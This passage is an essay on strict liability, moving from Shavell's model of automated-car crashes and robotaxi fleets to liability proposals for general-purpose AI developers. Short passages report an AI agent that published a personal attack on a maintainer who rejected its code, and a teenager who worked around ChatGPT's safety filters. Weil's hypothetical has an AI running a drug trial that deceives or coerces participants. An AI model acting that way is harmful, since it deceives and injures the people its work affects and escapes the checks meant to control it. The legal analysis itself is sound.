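Shavell's 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2020, applies this problem to a future in which every car drives itself. The result is awkward for supporters of strict liability. Suppose A and B own automated cars that collide, and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000.

| Rule | A's own loss | A receives | A pays | A bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
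| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the other owner | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The same is true of B. Under ordinary strict liability, A and B pay for each other's losses and the payments cancel out. Each faces half the cost of the crash, as they would with no liability.

In Shavell's example, if A spends $1,000 more on a safer car, A and B will have 0.025 fewer crashes a year. That prevents $1,250 of harm but saves A only $625, so A doesn't spend the money. Driving an extra 1,000 miles a year causes 0.015 more crashes, which do $750 of harm, and A bears $375 of it. If the extra miles are worth $500 to A, A will drive them even though they do more harm than good.

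Making the manufacturers liable has the same result. A's manufacturer pays B and recovers the money by charging A a fee per mile. B's manufacturer compensates A. So A again faces a cost of $25,000 per crash, through the fee.

In Shavell's model, a manufacturer would build equally safe cars whether or not it had to pay for crashes. Without liability, buyers would bear their own losses and would therefore demand safer cars. This pressure from buyers is exactly as strong as the pressure from liability.

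If the damages go to the state, neither owner is compensated, so both would rely on their own insurance. A and B each bear $50,000, or $100,000 in total, for a crash that did $50,000 of harm. Because they are strangers who choose their cars and mileage separately, each compares the cost of a precaution with the full $50,000. If they made those choices together, the $100,000 total would make them too cautious.

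A fault rule can do better in this model than ordinary strict liability. If courts know the efficient level of safety, and a manufacturer that falls short must pay for the damage to the other car, all manufacturers will meet the standard, although people will still drive too much. (If the manufacturer owes damages only to its own customer, the rule has no effect, because the customer pays for them through the mileage fee.) Shavell's case against fault therefore relies heavily on courts knowing too little to set the standard well.

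The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every car is fully automated, and every crash involves exactly two cars.
- Both sides lose the same amount. If one loses $25,000 and the other $20,000, strict liability makes them swap bills, and neither faces the full $45,000. The average incentive is still the same as with no liability.
- People own the cars they travel in. The model has no rentals, so it has no robotaxis either.
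- Manufacturers compete with each other and charge for liability by the mile.
- People care only about average losses, so they treat a 10% chance of losing $10,000 like a certain loss of $1,000.
- Buyers know how safe each model is.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for robotaxis. In the 1980 paper, Shavell considered restaurants whose customers know the average risk of food poisoning but not the risk at any particular place. Without liability, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to do so. Robotaxi passengers are in much the same position, because they can't compare companies' crash rates. Strict liability could therefore give companies a much stronger incentive to protect passengers than no liability would.

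Payment to the state also creates a reason to hide crashes. A and B would save $50,000 between them by keeping quiet. Shavell expects electronic records to prevent this, which may be a bit optimistic given what Cruise left out of its crash reports.

In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner considers Shavell's proposal too outlandish for lawmakers to adopt. He adds that if Shavell is right, legal systems have been wrong for more than two thousand years to make people compensate those they harm. That implication is a good reason to check the model's assumptions, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the reasoning. Wagner also notes that Finsinger and Pauly proposed a similar "double liability rule" in 1990.

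### When the other party is a pedestrian or a human driver

When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm. Suppose the pedestrian loses $50,000 and the car is barely scratched. With no liability the company bears almost none of the loss, and with strict liability it bears all of it. The pedestrian owes nothing in return, so no payment offsets the company's. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defense may give tolerably good incentives here. But that again assumes the defense makes pedestrians careful. When it doesn't, the company has no financial reason to avoid hitting the careless ones.

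Robotaxis currently share the road mostly with human drivers, who are liable only if they were at fault. Shavell's numbers can be extended to that situation. Suppose that a robotaxi company is strictly liable to a human driver, and that each side loses $25,000:

| | Company bears | Human driver bears |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was careful | $50,000 | $0 |
| Driver was at fault, no defense | $25,000 | $25,000 |
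| Driver was at fault, full defense | $0 | $50,000 |

When the driver was careful, the company bears the full cost of the crash even without a payment to the state. When the driver was at fault and the company has a full defense, the driver pays for the damage to the robotaxi and can't recover anything from the company. The crash then costs the company nothing apart from bad publicity and injuries to its own passengers. A company using the fault test would resume driving after these crashes, and strict liability with a full defense would give it very little reason to examine them first.

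### A compensation fund

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would replace most injury lawsuits over automated cars with a fund that manufacturers pay for. Their model is workers' compensation, in which employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. The fund would start once a quarter of registered vehicles were automated cars that never need a human to take over at short notice. Until then, the existing law would apply. The main terms are:

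- The fund covers bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of an automated car, to people inside or outside it. Nobody has to prove a defect.
- It pays medical bills without a cap, apart from small deductibles and co-payments. It also pays up to $1 million for lost wages, up to $500,000 for the pain and disability of lasting injuries, and up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who dies.
- Victims can't sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages after especially bad conduct. They can still sue outsiders, such as a hacker who caused the crash.
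- Manufacturers pay by market share at first. Once there is enough data, each one pays according to how many claims its cars generate and how large they are.

Charging companies by market share would greatly weaken their incentive to make their cars safer. A company with a fifth of the market would pay a fifth of every claim, no matter who built the car. If it prevented $1 million in claims by making its own cars safer, it would save only $200,000.

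Abraham and Rabin want manufacturers to pay even when something outside their control goes wrong. If two cars collide because one of them fails to communicate, the manufacturer of the other car would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers. This would give the manufacturer a reason to design cars that can cope with another car's failure.

They are less sure about human drivers. One option is to let even negligent drivers claim from the fund, because automated cars should ideally be able to avoid drunk or distracted people. But they accept that some of these crashes will be unavoidable, and suggest excluding drivers whose negligence was egregious when the automated car contributed very little to the crash. They would also exclude a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car, so the fund would have to decide whether that exclusion covers a case like Herzberg's.

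In Shavell's model, a fund like this would change little when two automated cars collide, because it compensates both sides and the manufacturers pass the cost on. It would have much more effect on crashes with pedestrians, and on companies whose customers can't tell how safe the cars are.

### Keeping liability for defects, or rules of the road

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld would keep product liability but give manufacturers a clear target while automated and conventional cars share the road. As Abraham and Rabin describe the proposal, a manufacturer would not be liable for its cars' design if testing before launch showed that they were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and if it warned consumers about the remaining risks.

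This would reduce the uncertainty that Marchant and Bazzi worry about, since a jury couldn't pick out one missing feature after a crash. But the incentive to improve would weaken once a company reached the target. If conventional cars cause $100 of harm per 1,000 miles, a company that has cut its cars' harm to $50 would save nothing in design claims by spending another $10 to reach $30.

Abraham and Rabin think the target is too easy, because some forecasters expect automated cars to eliminate 80% to 90% of crashes. They also object to comparing a product with the one it replaces. A chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

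A pre-launch average would also help little after a crash has revealed a specific flaw. Cruise's cars might have passed a test based on that average and still had software that made them pull over with a person underneath.

Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, would leave the liability rules alone and update the rules of the road instead. Richard Epstein, a law professor, divides crashes between two parties into four cases:

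- Both followed the rules. Neither owes the other anything, though a third person who caused the crash might.
- Only A followed them. B pays for A's losses and bears B's own.
- Only B followed them. A pays for B's losses and bears A's own.
- Neither followed them. They share the losses by some formula, such as half each.

Epstein calls this system strict liability because it ignores how hard a party tried to follow the rules. But a party pays only if it broke a rule, so the system is much closer to a fault test than to strict liability in Shavell's sense. A developer whose robotaxi obeys every rule usually owes nothing, however slowly the car reacts.

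Epstein keeps an exception for last clear chance. A party that knows about the other's mistake must make a reasonable effort to prevent the harm, but gets the benefit of the doubt if it acted in good faith. It isn't obvious how to apply good faith to software that has detected a pedestrian and keeps misclassifying her.

The main attraction of strict liability is that courts don't have to work out whether each precaution was worth its price, which Epstein argues could cost more than the claim itself. Epstein also raises a fair concern that if damages went to the state, victims would have no reason to sue, and enforcement would depend entirely on the competence of officials. The problem Shavell describes arises whenever both parties lose something, even if neither did anything wrong, so Epstein's objection that both parties are rarely at fault misses the point.

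### Insurance, bankruptcy and unclaimed damages

A company with insurance doesn't pay most claims directly, so its incentive to take care depends on the premium. Suppose an insurer charges $50 per 1,000 miles regardless of how careful the company is. In the example at the start of this section, the company would pay a total of $80 if it spent $30 on care and $50 if it spent nothing, so it would spend nothing. If the premium matched the expected harm, the company would spend $30, as it should.

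Shavell expects premiums for automated cars to follow the risk fairly well, because insurers can observe mileage and how risky each vehicle is per mile. Abraham and Rabin think liability gives ordinary drivers only a weak incentive, because its main effect is a higher premium later. Insurers would find it hard to price coverage for a fleet returning with new software, because the new version has no crash record.

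Bankruptcy limits the incentive too. Suppose a startup with $10 million faces a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would do $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the startup can lose only the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is $100,000. It wouldn't pay $200,000 for a precaution that eliminated the danger. A suspension can make this worse, because a company that will go bankrupt unless it resumes has little left to lose. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer checks what it is covering.

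Some victims never make a claim. If claims cover only half the harm, the company in the example faces $25 per 1,000 miles instead of $50. Strict liability should encourage more people to claim, because it removes the expensive argument about defects. Abraham and Rabin cite research from the 1980s in which legal fees used up 45 cents of every dollar spent on car injury suits, and a 1991 estimate that a true no-fault system would use about seven cents. Even so, someone with a bruised knee may not claim. Courts could make up the difference by awarding more to those who do sue, but they would have to guess how many victims did not.

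### Could strict liability keep safer cars off the road?

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its cars cause, but doesn't reward it for the harm they prevent. People who escape injury because a robotaxi replaced a human driver don't know it and don't pay the company for it.

Strict liability can discourage people from switching to safer robotaxis if the law is more lenient with human drivers. Suppose a human-driven car does $100 of harm per 1,000 miles, but drivers and their insurers pay for only $40 of it, because they are liable only for negligence and some victims don't claim. Over the same distance, a robotaxi does $50 of harm and its operator spends $30 on care. If the two cost the same in every other way, replacing the human-driven car saves society $20. But under strict liability the operator bears the full $80, while the driver and insurer still pay only $40. Some people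 will keep driving because it is cheaper, and more people will get hurt than if they had switched.

Under negligence, the robotaxi company would pay only its $30 for care, and people would have a reason to switch to robotaxis. So strict liability can improve a company's precautions and still do harm overall by making the service too expensive. Making human drivers strictly liable too would solve this by raising their costs to $100, but it would be very unpopular. A subsidy for robotaxis could also work. Abraham and Rabin suggest a temporary tax credit for people who buy automated cars, to offset the cost of compensating people in conventional ones.

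They doubt that overdeterrence will be a serious problem, because they expect the technology to be very profitable and think the cost of a fund would be easier to predict than the cost of lawsuits. They give no figures to support this. Waymo's promise to accept liability suggests that at least one rich company can bear something similar, but a small competitor might not be able to.

### Evidence from places where motorists usually pay

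The Netherlands has had a version of strict liability for decades. Under Article 185 of its Road Traffic Act 1994, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable by default when it hits a pedestrian or cyclist, whoever was at fault. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, lawmakers chose this rule because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be seriously injured in a crash with a much heavier vehicle. The owner can escape liability by proving force majeure, which means roughly that the driver could have done nothing to prevent the crash. Courts treat victims under 14 differently from older ones.

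It is hard to tell whether strict liability prevents crashes. *Research Report on Strict Liability* describes a 2004 British government study of children's road safety, which noted that the countries with the best records had strict liability. But countries whose liability laws protect cyclists may also build safer streets for them.

Dutch death rates don't settle the question either. According to the International Transport Forum (ITF), the Netherlands had 3.8 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2019, down from 7.3 in 2000. The EU average in 2019 was 5.1. The liability rule was in force throughout those years, so its introduction can't explain the fall. Bike Delaware's *Crash Liability* quotes a cycling blogger, Hembrow, who points out that the current rule dates only from the 1990s, when most Dutch people already cycled.

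The most useful evidence comes from a study in the journal Safety Science of why cycling in the Netherlands is so safe. According to the cycling news site road.cc, the researchers credited high bicycle use, low cycling speeds, areas closed to through traffic, and a motorway network that carries many of the cars. They did not find that strict liability had made a major difference.

Some supporters of the rule have other aims. In *Strict Liability in Cycling Laws to Ready the Roads*, Maker argues for a similar rule in the United States because injured cyclists often get no compensation and because fear of a crash discourages people from cycling.

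There is no good evidence that making motorists pay regardless of fault reduces crashes. Strict liability could still have a larger effect on a robotaxi company. An insured driver who hits a cyclist may pay somewhat more for insurance the next year but can't do much about slow reflexes, whereas a robotaxi company can study its logs and change the software in thousands of cars at once. However, nobody seems to have tested whether strict liability makes such companies do this sooner.

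### What liability adds to the decision to resume

Suppose a company has parked its fleet after a crash that another driver caused. Its engineers have discovered that the software is slow to recognize stopped cars, a flaw that matters only in crashes that other people start. The repair will take three weeks. The fleet normally drives a million miles a week and earns $500,000 a week after other costs, so waiting would cost the company $1.5 million.

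If the flaw adds $200 of expected harm per 1,000 miles, three weeks of driving will add $600,000, and at $600 per 1,000 miles it will add $1.8 million. A company that pays only when it is at fault would resume immediately in both cases. Under strict liability with no defense, it would resume in the first case and wait in the second. It would also have a reason to look for a compromise, such as keeping the cars off the streets where the flaw is most dangerous.

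Strict liability therefore puts a price on resuming, and the price is the same whoever starts the next crash. But the company still decides whether to resume, using its own estimate of the risk. If its engineers think the flaw adds $200 of harm and the real figure is $600, the company will resume and learn of the mistake from the injuries. Payment may also take years, as it has in *Benavides*, and it cannot compensate someone who has died.

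Even Epstein, who trusts the traditional liability rules, doesn't think they should decide who may drive. Nobody wants a system that lets anyone use the highway as long as they are liable for the damage, whether or not they can pay. No private person can know in advance which driver to take to court, so Epstein would have the state, which operates the roads, license drivers and vehicles and suspend the dangerous ones. The state will sometimes step in too late and sometimes stop people who would have done no harm, and Epstein sees no fixed rule for balancing those errors.

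A regulator deciding whether this fleet can return would need to know how the software behaves around stopped cars and how well the repair works. If the company can afford to pay damages, its willingness to accept strict liability suggests that it believes its own estimate of the risk, but the regulator would still have to check that estimate.

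## How would strict liability apply to developers of general-purpose AI?

Robotaxis are a fairly simple case for strict liability. One company usually writes the software, runs the cars and decides where they drive, and a crash happens at a known place and time and is recorded in a log. General-purpose AI is a harder case. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may write code, discuss a diagnosis and book a flight, so it has no equivalent of injuries per million miles, and careful conduct differs from task to task.

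Several parties besides the developer may also have contributed to the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a February 2026 case involving an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks in many steps. A software maintainer rejected code the agent had written, and reported that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and blog, and reportedly hadn't read the post. The operator, the maker of the agent software and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the other two.

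The effect of a suspension also depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with a copy can keep running the model, and the developer can't take the copies back.

The losses could also exceed what any company could pay. But the most immediate difference is that users shape what general-purpose AI does, which makes them easy to blame.

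### Blaming the user in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for negligence and strict product liability. Even the strict liability claims require the Raines to show a defect in the design or the warnings. They also argue that the harm was avoidable because, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

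In its November 25 court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, in a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism. The company said he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

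On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It later announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts to parents if the system determines that a teenager may be in distress, Carrier Management reports.

These changes don't prove that OpenAI was at fault, because a company can sincerely believe it didn't cause a death and still see how to make another less likely. But a filter needs work if some teenagers in distress will get around it, even if they break the terms of use by doing so. If OpenAI had suspended ChatGPT for teenagers and made a finding of misuse the condition for resuming, a court that accepted the misuse defense would have cleared it to resume without parental controls, alerts or better filters.

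The courts have moved much more slowly than the product has changed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the coordinated cases. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits.

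### Where mock jurors put an AI system's blame

An AI system can't be a defendant, so a jury would have to divide the blame among people and companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise give the AI.

The study recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise the percentages.

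Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
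| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. C gave the company a smaller share than before, even though there was now more blame to divide among the remaining parties. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under A's answer and $30,000 under C's.

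"Leakage" here means that the AI's blame goes to the victim or the user. If the company should have absorbed all of that blame, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%). If the fair result is to scale up everyone's share in proportion, as B did, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%).

The lower figure is safer to rely on, because the higher one assumes that the company is responsible for everything its AI does. The researchers don't commit to that view, and they wrote two of the four stories so that the company had no causal part in the harm. The participants also read short descriptions on a screen, and didn't hear from lawyers or deliberate with other jurors. Even so, C's kind of answer is a problem for anyone who uses fault as a condition for resuming deployment, because the company's share fell even though its conduct had not changed.

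The financial consequences affected people's answers less. In some states, once a share of the fault reaches a certain threshold, the victim gets nothing or one defendant may have to pay another's share. People who learned about such a threshold rarely moved their answers across it, and those who did gave other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full compensation from anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, which would reduce what victims lose to leakage between defendants.

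### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developers should pay for a class of AI harms without proof of carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer law review article, identifies two gaps in current law. The first is that an injured person has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and declining to build or deploy the system doesn't count. If nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution to name. This gap matters a great deal for decisions to resume deployment, because negligence law doesn't treat keeping a system switched off as a precaution.

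Courts could hold developers strictly liable by treating the development of unpredictable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. That category covers only uncommon activities, the restriction Shavell wants to drop. Whether AI counts as uncommon may depend on whether a court looks at using it or building it, since almost half of American adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026, but only a few companies train the most advanced models.

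The second gap is harder to fill. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could collect compensation. There might be no courts left, or the company might go bankrupt, so liability gives it less incentive to prevent the harm, as with a small startup. Weil's example in *Noema* is a system that kills one million people.

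Weil's answer is to charge for the risk of catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. The example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they become ill and sue. Each plaintiff would receive punitive damages of:

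S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm for which people could collect.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury would also halve the risk, it is 1. If they would cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
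- EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

Weil supposes that deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, but doesn't assign that risk a dollar value. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at a round $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. N is one millionth of that, or $80 billion.

Suppose the system did $200 million of ordinary harm, half of it by deceiving people and half through honest mistakes. Let E be 0.9 for the deceptions and 0.1 for the mistakes, so the average is 0.5. Two patients with identical $2 million injuries would then receive very different punitive damages:

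| Cause of the injury | Share of ordinary harm | EP ÷ EA | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1% | 1.8 | $1.44 billion |
| Honest mistake | 1% | 0.2 | $160 million |

The punitive awards total $80 billion across all victims. If the company prevented half of the ordinary injuries without making a catastrophe less likely, it would still owe $80 billion, divided among fewer people. It could reduce that amount only by making a catastrophe less likely or by preventing every ordinary injury.

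### Objections to pricing a catastrophe

The result depends heavily on N, which nobody can measure. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the company would owe $800 billion. Weil would have specialists test whether the system could cause particular kinds of disaster and how likely it is to do so. A jury would then choose an estimate that a reasonable person could have reached. This seems like the weakest part of the proposal, because reasonable people could disagree about the estimate by a factor of a hundred, and no later event would show who was right.

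Existing law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that hasn't happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules. In *Benavides*, three attorneys general wanted to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would give the deceived patient $6 million.

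Readers of Weil's summary raised several other objections:

- A catastrophe might come without any smaller incident first. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings.
- Companies might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing incidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil agrees that this is a risk, which is why the formula gives so much weight to EP.
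- Sharing liability among the programmers, the operator and the company might solve the problem of harms too large to pay for. Weil replies that this would raise the amount people could collect by less than a factor of ten, and wouldn't help if nobody were alive to sue.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability also does little to address races between AI labs. One lab's progress might push its rivals to be less cautious, and a court couldn't sensibly make the first lab pay for what the others did.

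Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses the risks that developers impose on other people.

Weil also assumes that a company would take a system off the market once its misalignment had been revealed, and would treat releasing any modified version as a new decision. The law on damages wouldn't require either. An $80 billion damages award would make most companies think hard about keeping a system in use, but it would come years after they had made that decision.

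### The Rhode Island bill

In 2025, two Rhode Island legislators introduced a much milder form of strict liability, without the punitive damages. Weil called it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). A revised version, H 8052, followed in February 2026. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a developer would have to pay for an injury, "regardless of the degree of care" it had taken, on these conditions:

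1. The AI system's conduct caused the injury.
2. The same conduct by an adult human of sound mind would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.
3. The user neither intended that conduct nor brought it about through negligence, and nor did any company that had modified the system.

Some torts depend on what a person intended or knew. For these, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had, unless the developer showed otherwise. The bill doesn't cover defamation, so it would be little help to the maintainer the agent attacked.

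H 8052 therefore ignores the developer's fault but keeps a fault test for the system. Software that behaves worse than a careful person would find that test hard to pass. A human driver who saw Elaine Herzberg as early as Uber's software detected her, and didn't brake, would surely have been negligent, so under the bill Uber would have been liable however carefully its engineers had worked. The safety driver's negligence might not have relieved Uber of liability, because her inattention didn't cause the software to keep misclassifying Herzberg.

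In *Raine*, the third condition could help OpenAI. The company would argue that Adam intended ChatGPT's conduct because he had worked around its filters, and the court would again have to decide whether to blame the user.

The larger gap involves systems that meet the human standard. Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The system misses a rare combination that a careful pharmacist could also have missed, and a patient's kidneys fail. The developer had known about the problem for two months and had a cheap fix ready, but hadn't installed it.

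The harm was clearly avoidable. But a human who made the same mistake wouldn't have been negligent, so the second condition isn't met and the developer isn't strictly liable.

The patient might be worse off than if the bill had never passed. Under today's law, the patient could argue that the developer was careless to delay the fix, or that the fix was a reasonable alternative design. H 8052 gives the developer an "absolute defense" if its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, and the defense extends to claims under "the common law or existing statutes". It adds little protection against the new strict liability, because the patient already has to show that the system fell below the human standard. Its main effect would be to defeat the older claims:

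| | System did worse than a careful human | System met the human standard, but a feasible fix would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The patient must prove carelessness or a defect | The patient can win by pointing to the fix |
| H 8052 | The developer pays, however careful it was | The developer pays nothing |

A second absolute defense covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system doesn't do what the user reasonably expected but does nothing that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it.

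These defenses would become more valuable to developers as AI improved. If a system did a job better than any person, its developer could skip cheap safety improvements and owe nothing for the injuries those improvements would have prevented.

The defenses protect a "covered model", but H 8052 never defines the term, so a court would have to decide whether it means every AI system or only some.

### The industry's objections

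Strict liability gives developers an incentive to invest in safety, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing one. The bill's absolute defenses are the provisions that weaken this incentive. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked the House Judiciary Committee to hold the bill, and its *HB 8052* (2026) argues that liability without regard to care removes the incentive to invest in safety.

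TechNet's other objections are stronger. Nobody has established a human standard of care for everything a general-purpose model might do. A pharmacist's duties are fairly well defined, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot that spends months talking to a lonely teenager should be held to the standard of a friend, a teacher or a therapist, whose duties are very different. TechNet also worries about developers who publish their models for anyone to adapt. These developers could be liable for an injury from a use they didn't know about and couldn't stop, if nobody else had been negligent.

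The trade group would prefer defenses based on reasonable care, the state of the art and recognized safety frameworks. In the pharmacy case, a reasonable-care defense would help the patient more than H 8052 would, because a developer that delayed a cheap fix for two months would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Other laws and bills

| Measure | Effect on the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
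|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Liable if the system's conduct would be a tort or crime for a human | Went to House Judiciary in February 2026; not law |
| New York A 8833 | Similar, but only for the largest models and for injuries to people other than users | Went to an Assembly committee in January 2026; not law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protected from liability for some very large disasters | Introduced in 2026 |
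| California AB 316 | Can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense by itself | Law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for defective products, including software | Applies to products released from December 9, 2026 |

New York's bill, summarized in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), covers models that cost more than $100 million and exceed a computing-power threshold. It allows the same two defenses as Rhode Island's bill.

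The Illinois bill would do nearly the opposite. As introduced, it would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore escape liability for the kind of disaster that Weil wants it to pay for in advance.

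According to Yao, California's law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defense. But a developer can still argue that the user was to blame, so the law wouldn't prevent OpenAI's misuse defense.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the EU directive as strict liability and say that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI products. But the directive is strict only in the same limited sense as American product liability. In the pharmacy case, the question would be whether the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the developer couldn't defeat the claim simply by showing that a careful pharmacist might have made the same mistake.

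### When insurers reduce risk

None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to the notice for a February talk at Harvard College (2026). A company could train or deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. After an accident, the insurer would decide whether the system could return, and would lose money if it decided wrongly.

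*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm, given that coverage can also make companies less careful. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

The analysis has two steps. The first is to look for reasons why companies would take too little care without insurance. Trout finds several among frontier AI developers:

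- A race for market share gives them a reason to neglect safety.
- Safety research is expensive, and competitors benefit from it without paying.
- A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but that company would bear only part of the cost.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Insurers can try to reduce risk by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them, refusing coverage, paying for safety research, or leaving companies to bear part of each loss. But critics such as Abraham and Schwarcz have documented insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging box-checking.

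Trout concludes that insurance could help most with rare catastrophes that injure outsiders. The market already gives companies some reason to prevent small accidents and those that injure customers, so a broad requirement to buy ordinary coverage would do little good. Trout favors requiring only a few major developers to buy coverage, from a specialized insurer, for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the developers would own this insurer jointly, as a mutual, so that each would have a stake in its rivals' safety. The rules would forbid a developer from relying solely on an insurer that it alone owns.

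Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention. Coverage would also be hard to price, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. If the policy covered $50 billion of a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm, the insurer would have no financial stake in the other $950 billion.

### Anthropic's release pause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more traditional view of liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. But he also thinks that liability isn't enough to ensure safety, and that complying with regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

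The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a deployment decision that doesn't depend on fault. Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei says the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

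Anthropic has separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

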